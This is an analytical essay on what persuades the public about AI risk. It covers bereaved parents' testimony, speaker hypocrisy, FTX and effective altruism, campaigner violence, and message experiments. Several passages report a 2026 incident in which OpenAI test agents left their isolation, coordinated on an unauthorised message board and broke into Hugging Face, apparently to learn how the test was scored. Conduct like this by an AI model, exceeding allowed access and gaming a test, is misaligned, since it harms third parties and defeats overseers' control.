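The companies acted without waiting for legislation. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November. The lawsuits and the publicity each gave them a financial reason to act. According to Moen, Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and at least six more states did so on 14 October, all under consumer-protection law.

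### Searches for "AI regulation"

The strongest claim that these stories affect the wider public rests on internet search data. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to AI. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, even after the pause letter and the extinction statement.

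The paper gives two explanations for the public's interest. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and Adam's death gave them one. They also pay more attention to things they can relate to themselves, and any parent can imagine losing a child. In the paper's focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell and Adam. In its survey, messages about children did much better than messages about extinction.

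The timing makes it plausible that the stories caused the rise in searches, but there is no comparison group. In late August, many American students were also returning to school and starting to look for essay topics, and California's legislature was voting on several AI bills. Search figures are often relative to the busiest moment in the period, so "near zero" may only mean much lower than the peak. Someone who searches for "AI regulation" is curious about it but does not necessarily support it.

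The data also can't separate the effect of hearing from the parents from the effect of the facts they reported. The Raines' lawsuit put extracts from Adam's conversations into the news, and readers might have been just as shocked if a journalist had found the extracts.

### Warnings about loss of control

No one can testify to having lost a child to a superintelligent AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that this is one reason warnings of extinction do not move people, and contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Campaigners against nuclear war could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many of their listeners remembered the bombing of other cities. Survivors of Hiroshima had lived through a smaller version of the disaster they warned about.

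Some people think the chatbot deaths are a smaller version of losing control of AI. Nate Soares argued in September 2025 that Adam's case was an early sign of a much larger problem, because OpenAI had not wanted ChatGPT to behave as it did. The case supports the first step of the argument about training, that developers can produce behaviour they did not intend. It provides no evidence for the later steps, such as the claim that a more capable system would resist correction or could overpower people.

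The parents' explanation also differs from Soares's. Garcia and the Raines accuse the companies of deliberately making their products emotionally engaging and of neglecting safety. If they are right, a more responsible company could have prevented the harm, and liability or design rules might be enough. Soares thinks even a careful company could fail, because nobody knows how to give AI reliable aims. A listener moved by Garcia's story might therefore become angrier at Character.AI without becoming more worried about superintelligence.

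Garcia has direct experience of what a chatbot can do to a family, but Kubin and colleagues' result on relevance suggests that if she warned of extinction, listeners might consider that experience no more relevant than a bankruptcy is to gun policy. But readers often generalise from stories more than the facts justify, so some might conclude from a death linked to a chatbot that AI is dangerous in every way. A real case of harm did make catastrophic risk more plausible to Engagious's focus groups. No one seems to have tested experimentally whether a bereaved parent's story makes people more worried about losing control of AI.

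Engineers who have dealt with misbehaving AI systems would be more relevant witnesses. Staff at Hugging Face, for example, could describe what OpenAI's agents did when they broke in and how hard it was to stop them. That incident is closer to the danger Soares describes. Their story would probably be less absorbing than Garcia's, because nobody died.

Even if the parents' stories make people more worried about AI in general, the resulting measures may not help with loss of control. Age checks and break reminders would not restrain a system that was evading its developers. Independent testing and legal liability could help with both loss of control and the harms the parents describe. Legislators can also act on catastrophic risk without hearing from a bereaved witness. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before he signed the chatbot law. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they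 manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, though it is milder than the bill he had vetoed a year earlier.

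## How a speaker's own conduct affects the message

A speaker who ignores her own advice gives listeners reasons to doubt it. They may think she does not believe it, suspect that it is harder to follow than she admits, or resent her for demanding a sacrifice that she avoids. The advice can still be correct, as when a doctor who smokes tells patients that smoking is harmful.

The main experiments on this subject are about climate change and everyday misconduct, so their results carry over to AI only by analogy.

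### Climate researchers' carbon footprints

In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys in which Americans read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. The researcher's flying or home energy use varied between descriptions. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, a researcher who told an audience that his home used little energy scored 0.55, and one who admitted to a large house with high bills scored 0.00.

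Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, tested whether a speaker's own energy use also affects support for the public policies he recommends. They recruited 3,646 Americans online to read about a distinguished researcher who gave a talk recommending one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member then asked about his energy use at home. His credibility score was 0.51 if he had a modest, efficient home and 0.07 if he had a large, wasteful one.

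Support for his policy changed much less. For five of the six policies, it was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the researcher had a wasteful home. The sixth, renewable energy, was so popular that his conduct made no significant difference. Even the small drop is hard to justify logically, because a man with a large house can consistently want a carbon tax that would raise his own bills.

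The credibility figures probably exaggerate how much less people believed the researcher about the climate. Two of the six statements on the scale were about whether his behaviour matched his advice and whether he had good reasons for it. A reader could rate him poorly on both and still trust his science. The experiment also had no group that heard nothing about his home, so some of the gap may come from frugality raising his credibility rather than waste lowering it. The participants were more liberal and better educated than Americans in general.

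The researcher regained most of his lost credibility if he had changed his behavior. In a separate survey of 1,772 people, some participants learned that he used to fly all over the world or run a wasteful home but had since partly or completely changed his ways. They found him almost as credible as a researcher with a small footprint, even when the change was only partial, such as flying to only two talks a year.

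Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) quotes Attari saying that climate researchers, including herself and her two co-authors, needed to make strong efforts to cut their carbon footprints. A later article on the same research, Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, calls that advice incomplete. It also notes that people reacted more strongly to energy use at home than to flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's footprint. People apparently did not judge the researcher by how much harm he did, and they may have excused the flights as part of his job.

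There is also some evidence that doesn't come from surveys. Attari and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a campaign to get households in Connecticut to install solar panels. Volunteers who had themselves installed panels through the campaign recruited about 63% more households than volunteers who had not.

For AI, the nearest equivalents might be a campaigner who writes her speeches with a chatbot or a professor who owns shares in a chip company. One person's use of a chatbot adds almost nothing to the risk of losing control of AI, and a ban on superintelligence would not require her to give it up. The climate evidence suggests that some listeners would still hold it against her, but that it would probably hurt her credibility much more than it hurt support for her proposal. Company leaders who build what they warn about are more open to this criticism, because their work contributes directly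 to the danger they describe.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites for deceiving them rather than for being inconsistent or weak-willed. A hypocrite who condemns an act implies that she does not do it herself, and so gains a good reputation she does not deserve.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies that tested this explanation. In the first, 619 people read about characters discussing someone else's misconduct, such as a runner taking banned drugs or a student cheating in an exam. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they knew nothing about that character's own behavior. In the second, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than plainly claiming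 not to do it. In the third, which was about illegal music downloads, readers had a lower opinion of a downloader who condemned the practice than of one who lied about doing it.

The fourth study is the most useful for anyone who has to warn about something they take part in. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it. Readers judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. The final study showed that the confession has to be relevant. Readers did not forgive a character who condemned one act, secretly did it and confessed to a different, equally serious one.

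By this account, an AI engineer who says "this work is dangerous and I do it too" should lose less trust than one who criticises a rival laboratory and hides his own involvement in similar work. But the studies measured how much readers liked and trusted invented characters, not whether they accepted a factual claim. Many warnings about AI also don't condemn anyone. A scientist who says that training can produce unintended behaviour hasn't claimed to be virtuous, so listeners have less reason to feel cheated if they learn that she consults for Google.

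Honesty also has limits as a defence. Huppert and colleagues (2023), in research they summarise for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, found that people who admit a moral rule has exceptions can fare even worse than hypocrites. The two results are compatible because an honest hypocrite still condemns the act without qualification. "Racing to build AI is wrong, and I am doing it" may therefore go down better than "racing to build AI is sometimes justified", although the second may more accurately describe what the speaker thinks.

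### Sam Bankman-Fried and effective altruism

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was the best-known donor in the effective altruism movement. Some of the movement's members concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money, and its donors, including Bankman-Fried's foundation, have paid for much of the research and campaigning on AI safety. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after using customers' deposits to cover the losses of his trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

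Bankman-Fried had said he was getting rich to give the money away, so his crimes looked like hypocrisy on a huge scale. The movement's leaders had praised him and taken his money, which raised doubts about their judgement. Some critics also thought the movement's results-focused philosophy had encouraged him to think that good ends excused fraud.

Surveys found that FTX's collapse damaged the movement's reputation widely among its own members but hardly at all among the public. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities asked members how satisfied they were with the movement and how satisfied they recalled being before the collapse. On average, satisfaction had fallen by 0.54 points on a ten-point scale. Of the 951 members who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied than before and 4% were more satisfied, according to a comment on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a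 June 2023 forum post that compiled several surveys. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. In a later Rethink Priorities survey, trust in key organisations was slightly lower still.

Members' actions changed as well as their statements. New pledges to give away a tenth of income fell by about 70% in 2023. Disillusionment is a plausible cause, but the movement also had less money for recruiting because the FTX foundation had closed.

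Surveys of American adults before and after FTX collapsed found that few people knew of effective altruism, so most had no opinion of it to change. About 99% of those who did know of it never mentioned FTX, and their attitudes stayed positive and may have improved. Among 233 students who had come across the movement, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. After reading respondents' explanations of effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1–2% really knew what it was. Far more people, 16%, had heard of FTX.

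Among people who could clearly explain effective altruism, those who had heard of FTX gave the movement a lower average rating (4.4) than those who had not (5.6). This is weak evidence that the scandal caused the gap. The comparison includes only 56 people, one percent of 5,600, and those who had heard of FTX probably follow the news more closely and may have seen other criticisms of the movement there.

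None of these surveys included a question about whether Bankman-Fried's fraud made people doubt that AI is dangerous. They also provide little information about legislators and their staff, who are more likely than most people to have heard of both the movement and the scandal. The forum post reports claims that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, but it has no data on those people.

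### How opponents of regulation have used the link

Effective altruism became a political target in September 2026, after Altman and Amodei called for slower AI development. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that its under secretary Emil Michael traced the push for AI safety to an ideology he called "pretty dystopian". David Sacks called the linked organisations that wanted tougher rules a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

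Conservative commentators brought Bankman-Fried into the debate over AI safety. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, used him against Anthropic, the company that had most recently asked for restraint. The title's financial claim has a basis in fact, since FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. But the FTX bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors, so Bankman-Fried gained nothing from Anthropic's later success. Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, called the movement the "atheist religion of the global tech elite", which might put off religious conservatives who would otherwise share the movement's worries about AI.

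The movement also has critics on the left. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) begins the case against effective altruism with Bankman-Fried and describes Amodei as one of the very first effective altruists. Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as one, although many of the company's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement. Both accounts could be true, because people can take part in a movement without calling themselves members.

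A fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange is some evidence about whether the leaders of effective altruism are good judges of character, and a donor deciding whether to trust them with money should take it into account. It is no evidence about how AI systems behave, so a legislator deciding whether to require safety tests has much less reason to consider it. Hinton and Bengio did not come to their views through effective altruism, and they would have the same arguments if the movement had never existed.

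Public opinion is also evidence against the idea that only a small, sect-like movement worries about AI. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll were worried about human survival. Only 1–2% of adults could describe the movement the year before, so hardly any of the worried respondents can have been followers. The movement may still have influenced them indirectly, by paying for research and campaigns that later made the news.

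Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, thinks opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, and observes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. That growth is a reason to doubt that the attacks had a large immediate effect, but they could have lowered concern while Altman's and Amodei's warnings, which were in the news during the same weeks, raised it. The attacks might also do more harm over time by teaching Republicans to associate safety rules with their political opponents. Republicans were already less supportive of effective altruism's ideas in Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey. Among people who had never heard of the movement and read a short description of it, support was 50% for Republicans and 67% for Democrats.

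### Who pays the people who warn

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the movement's money. Sacks complains that it buys regulation that would hold back American companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the movement has grown too close to those companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, accuses the technology industry of using the movement to look virtuous.

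Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has close ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. These ties give the funder a reason to prefer moderate rules to a ban that would close Anthropic, which supports Williams. They fit poorly with the idea that the funder wants to cripple the industry, though it could want strict rules and still hope that Anthropic thrives under them.

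Funding can mislead a non-specialist even when every researcher is honest. If one donor pays for 20 reports on the danger of AI and nobody pays for reports arguing that it is safe, a voter who counts reports will overestimate how many experts are worried. The donor has not made any report less accurate, so a careful listener would discount the number of reports more than their arguments, and would do the same with the other side, which has far more money to spend.

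### Alex Bores and Palantir

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. By then Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and a political fund called Leading the Future had named him its first target. The fund opposed state AI laws like his and had raised more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

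The advertisements against Bores were largely about his career. He worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, while it supplied software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The advertisements accused him of making money from that work. The charge was serious in a Democratic primary, where most voters strongly opposed ICE, but it had nothing to do with whether AI developers should publish safety plans.

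Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of its work with ICE. If that was true, he had followed the example of the reformed climate researchers and the approach implied by Jordan and colleagues' theory, because he acknowledged the job rather than hiding it. Voters would still have struggled to check why he resigned. He also pointed out that a founder of Palantir was helping to pay for the attack. That was good evidence that the fund did not object to Palantir's business, but it did not settle whether Bores should have stayed there for five years.

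His supporters had interests of their own. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and spent money to help him. Voters who disliked the influence of AI companies could therefore see it on both sides.

The result of the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 cannot show how the Palantir attack affected the vote, because voters were also comparing the candidates' records, personalities and positions on many issues besides AI. Bores's rivals included Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman Jerrold Nadler had endorsed, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. The advertisements may have lost Bores some votes and won him others by making him better known and letting him run as the man the AI industry feared. Only a randomised experiment could isolate their effect, and even that would measure opinions of Bores rather than of the RAISE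 Act.

### Threats and violence by campaigners

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after a reported threat from a man who had helped found Stop AI, a small protest group. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and abandoned the group's commitment to non-violence. It cut ties with him and warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous.

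A more serious attack followed in April 2026, when a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document about AI causing human extinction. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted in its public chat forum but had no role in the organisation. Altman asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

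Some critics argued that such violence follows naturally from telling people that AI will kill everyone. A frightened person might well conclude that violence is justified, which is a reason for campaigners to say clearly and often that they reject it. But the warning does not justify violence, because burning one executive's house would not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and would make governments less willing to negotiate the treaty that most of these campaigners want. The risk of provoking violence also has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

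No one seems to have published a measurement of how either incident affected opinions of AI safety proposals. Worry about AI remained high in polls from autumn 2026, but those polls came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the break-in could have hidden any loss of support.

Experiments on other movements suggest that the attacks would have done some harm. In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in which people read about protesters for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, and in five of the experiments they also supported its central cause less. But in two later experiments by Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, with 2,772 participants, people who read about a faction with radical tactics were more supportive of a moderate faction in the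 same movement, which looked reasonable by comparison.

PauseAI could conceivably gain in the same way from the contrast with an arsonist, but only if the audience sees them as belonging to separate factions. Most people know too little about AI campaigners to tell one group from another, so it would be unwise to count on this.

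## How much the speaker matters next to the message and events

In Attari and colleagues' experiment, people found the climate researcher much less credible when his home wasted energy, but their support for his policies fell only a little. Whether campaigners should worry about such a small effect depends partly on how much they could gain by rewriting the message instead. An accident or a scandal can also change opinions, whoever is speaking.

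### Experiments that vary the speaker

Brodeur and colleagues varied both the message and the messenger in their experiment on AI and the environment, and the message changed beliefs far more.

This comparison exaggerates the importance of the message because the two texts differed much more than the messengers did. One text reported that AI, combined with energy policies and cleaner power, could cut energy use in buildings by 40%, and the other that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Neither messenger had a name, a career or an obvious motive. Someone campaigning for AI safety is choosing between versions of the same warning, which probably differ much less in their effects than a warning and a reassurance do.

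The messenger may also have affected policy support more than belief. The unfavourable text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist. The average for the two messengers was 5.4 points, which implies about 3 points for the news outlet. The difference between messengers was not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

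Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 home heating experiment by Hafner and others that compared four types of messenger who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. There too, the content of the message had a substantial effect and the messenger did not.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, in which about 34,000 people watched campaign advertisements or an unrelated one. The average campaign advertisement changed how favourably people viewed a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point. It made little difference whether a candidate or an outside group had paid for the advertisement, but candidates and outside groups made different advertisements, so the experiments did not test the same message from different senders. Viewers also already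 knew a great deal about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Most people know much less about AI safety proposals, so there is more room for both the message and the speaker to change their minds.

Speakers sometimes matter a great deal. Tappin and colleagues found that a party leader's position, which told people which side their party was on, often changed opinions more than the arguments did. Yale students in 1951 accepted claims from Oppenheimer that they rejected from *Pravda*, which almost everyone distrusted. A campaigner choosing between two respected professors should expect a much smaller difference.

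### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No one seems to have published an experiment that presents the same AI safety argument from speakers with different life stories, such as someone who resigned and someone who stayed, or a bereaved parent and a professor. The closest is Zhang's experiment in China, which varied only the type of source, such as a government or an AI company. The Lynas experiment varied a speaker's story, but the topic was genetically modified crops. Any estimate of how much Hinton's resignation or Kokotajlo's refusal adds to their arguments about AI is therefore a guess based on research on other subjects.

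The experiment would be easy to design. All but one group would read the same short argument that training can give an AI system aims its developers did not intend. One of these groups would learn only that the author was an AI researcher. Others would also learn that she had resigned from an AI company, given up valuable shares, won a major prize or once dismissed the danger herself. The last group would read nothing, to show whether the argument had any effect.

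A study of speaker effects would also benefit from including a text that should change opinions whoever wrote it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether human-like descriptions of AI systems affect people's views. Besides the four sets of readings that tested this, the researchers gave some participants a "Doomsday" set about severe, large-scale risks, to check that a single reading session could detectably change views. Without such a check, a finding that the speaker made no difference might only mean that people had not read carefully.

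The main difficulty is the number of people needed. Suppose 50% of readers support a pause when the author is simply a researcher, and 53% would support it if they knew she had resigned. Two random groups will usually differ by a few points even if the resignation has no effect. Researchers normally accept a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, and want at least an 80% chance, called power, of detecting an effect that exists. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

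n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share who support the pause and d is the difference to be detected. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% power. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.03, each group needs about 4,360 people. Comparing six versions of the author would take about 26,000.

Small experiments can detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more, such as 30% versus 70%. YouGov's April 2023 experiment on the pause letter had about 330 people per version, enough to detect a difference of about 11 points. Brodeur and colleagues wanted at least 394 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. None of these studies could rule out a speaker effect of three points.

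Researchers need fewer participants if they measure opinions both before and after people read the text, because much of the variation between people exists beforehand. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, the groups can be about half as large. But some people will repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

### Messages that change beliefs

Researchers have tested messages about AI risk more often than they have tested speakers. In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis ran an early test for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks. She found that news articles and videos could lead more Americans and Dutch people to see AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The idea was new to most people then, and the organisation itself measured awareness at 7% early that year, so the result is a poor guide to what the same articles would achieve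 now.

The largest test is by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), who ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the complaint that warnings of extinction distract the public from current problems. Such warnings could still distract legislators, who have time to pass only so many laws.

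Warnings also vary in how frightening they are. For a master's dissertation, an Oxford student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group, and posted the results online under the name Johanna. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

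The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. Support for a six-month pause was highest among readers of the frightening article. People who fear AI and doubt that a regulator could cope might well prefer to stop development altogether.

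Readers found the frightening article less believable, which offset some of its effect on perceived risk. A trusted speaker might therefore add more to an alarming message than to a reassuring one, though the experiment did not vary the speaker. It also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other feature of the texts could explain the differences. Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution.

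In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared an appeal to authority with three other ways of explaining the danger. Each of 100 Americans read one of four short texts, then rated how it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation of AI, from −1 (less) to 3 (much more).

| Text | Average time taken | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
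|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried about extinction | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes its goals literally and seeks useful means to them | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| An analogy with an eight-year-old, about superintelligence | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| A story about gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The text about experts did about as well as the two explanations and took people half as long. If a larger study found the same, it would suggest that many people are willing to accept the danger on authority, even though messages about scientific agreement on other subjects have usually changed beliefs only slightly. But each text had just 25 readers, and the differences between the four were not significant, so the story may have done best by luck.

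Wilson also reports that 79% of participants became more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulation. These figures are almost certainly too high as estimates of persuasion. The study had no control group, a fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and the question about concern had three answers for more concern but only one for less. Participants had also just read a warning, so they could easily guess which answer Wilson hoped for.

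The story's good result at least fits research on absorbing narratives. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* suggests that vivid stories may raise concern about AI, particularly if they put a human face on the risk. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to keep length and tone constant. The person in the story could be a victim rather than the speaker, so a campaigner with no personal loss could use the same technique.

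### Messages that move people to act

Warnings of extinction do much worse when researchers ask people what would make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking.

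Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and extinction last. The three messages about children also did well, and their results varied least, so the theme seems to work regardless of wording. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking of messages does not show how well any of them work. Suppose reading about jobs made 8% more people willing to write to their representatives, and reading about extinction made 5% more willing. Extinction would rank below jobs even though it was worth talking about. The same ranking could appear if neither message led anybody to write. The survey cannot distinguish between these cases because it had no group that read nothing and did not measure action.

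People may find a message compelling and still not act on it. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat from AI as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

In a randomised trial published in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, gave 3,467 British adults texts about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are positions on an index, not percentages of people who would act. The trial also included a real action, signing a petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants had done by the end.

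Social Change Lab planned to have eight groups in each country, according to its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial followed that plan, each group had about 430 people. That would be enough to detect a difference of about eight percentage points in the share who signed, so the low score for extinction is less likely to be due to chance than any result in Wilson's pilot.

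Even within Social Change Lab's research, the harm that concerned people most may not have been the one they were most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that the organisation found the greatest concern about AI-enabled warfare, and infers that warfare is the harm most likely to provoke protest. The index gives reason to doubt that inference, because it ranked environmental harm first.

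A message can easily make people think a risk is greater without getting many of them to act. Many people have given little thought to AI causing extinction, so one article can change their estimate considerably. But to act, they must also think they can do something useful. Someone who learns that a data centre may raise her electricity bill can object at a council meeting and see whether the council refuses permission, but she has no such meeting to attend if she learns that a company on another continent might build an uncontrollable AI. Research on health warnings supports this explanation. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of many experiments and found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could take effective action.

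*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers another explanation, that people dismiss the message to protect themselves from reminders of death. It acknowledges that this idea comes from research on other subjects. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Johanna count against a strong version of it, because readers became more worried about catastrophe, which should not have happened if they were dismissing the message. A milder version is still possible, in which people accept the danger and then avoid thinking about it.

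If the problem is that people see nothing useful to do, a more admired speaker will not solve it. An unknown campaigner who can name a bill and the date of the vote might achieve more than a Nobel laureate who only describes the danger.

Campaigns about jobs or children, such as those using the bereaved parents' stories, may win support for measures that do nothing about loss of control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that such campaigns could still lead to broader rules, much as worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into environmental policy, but only if campaigners deliberately make the connection.

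### The Harvard audience

Kestin and Soares measured an audience's response to a warning delivered in person. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard in March 2026, drawing on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience members asked questions afterward.

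The average estimate of the risk rose by about six points, but 54 of the 89 people who answered both surveys gave the same answer twice, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so the surveys would have missed any change within a range.

Newcomers moved the most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

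| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if the arguments persuaded people, because those who already knew them had less to learn. But newcomers also have fewer ways to judge an argument, so they may have relied more on Soares's confidence or the prestige of the setting. The drop among experts amounts to a change of just two people.

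The study had no control group, and Soares, who was trying to persuade the audience, was one of its two authors. Anonymity probably eased the pressure to agree with him. However, 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disagreed with Soares were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average among those who answered both would overstate his success.

The audience was also unusual. Its median answer was in the 40–60% range before anyone had spoken, while AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. An instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded may explain part of that gap, but people who attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more worried than most. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a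 global priority, compared with 93% of this audience beforehand. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

### Three executives and a break-in

The consultancy Engagious compared a speaker-based argument with an event, though not in a controlled experiment. In late July and mid-August 2026, it held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. The script began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed regulations.

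In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. The new version worked much better, and many participants were horrified.

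The break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Non-specialists can connect this to the argument about training without following the technical details, because the agents pursued a high score in a way nobody had intended.

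Engagious removed the executives and added the break-in at the same time, and the second script might have done just as well if it had kept the executives. Separating the two effects would take four scripts (executives only, break-in only, both, and neither), randomly assigned to participants. Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI made people "dumber", which participants had not believed of themselves, with the claim that AI was "dehumanizing". It did not publish the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small.

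Even a perfect comparison would have shown only that an incident persuades people more than these three executives do. All of them sell AI, and many people distrust the industry's leaders. A retired general or a pastor might have persuaded more conservatives. The break-in could also change how people hear the executives. Altman's warnings are harder to dismiss as advertising after his own company's agents have attacked another business.

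Winning support for the measures may not have required making catastrophe believable. In the first round, Engagious found that participants backed all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives preferred specific rules like these to "more regulation" in general. The break-in probably did more to show why the rules were urgent than to make them popular.

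Its effect on the wider public is harder to measure. Most Americans were already worried about AI before it happened, and the polls from autumn 2026 also followed Altman's and Amodei's calls for slower development. A clear estimate would require asking similar people the same question just before and just after the news.

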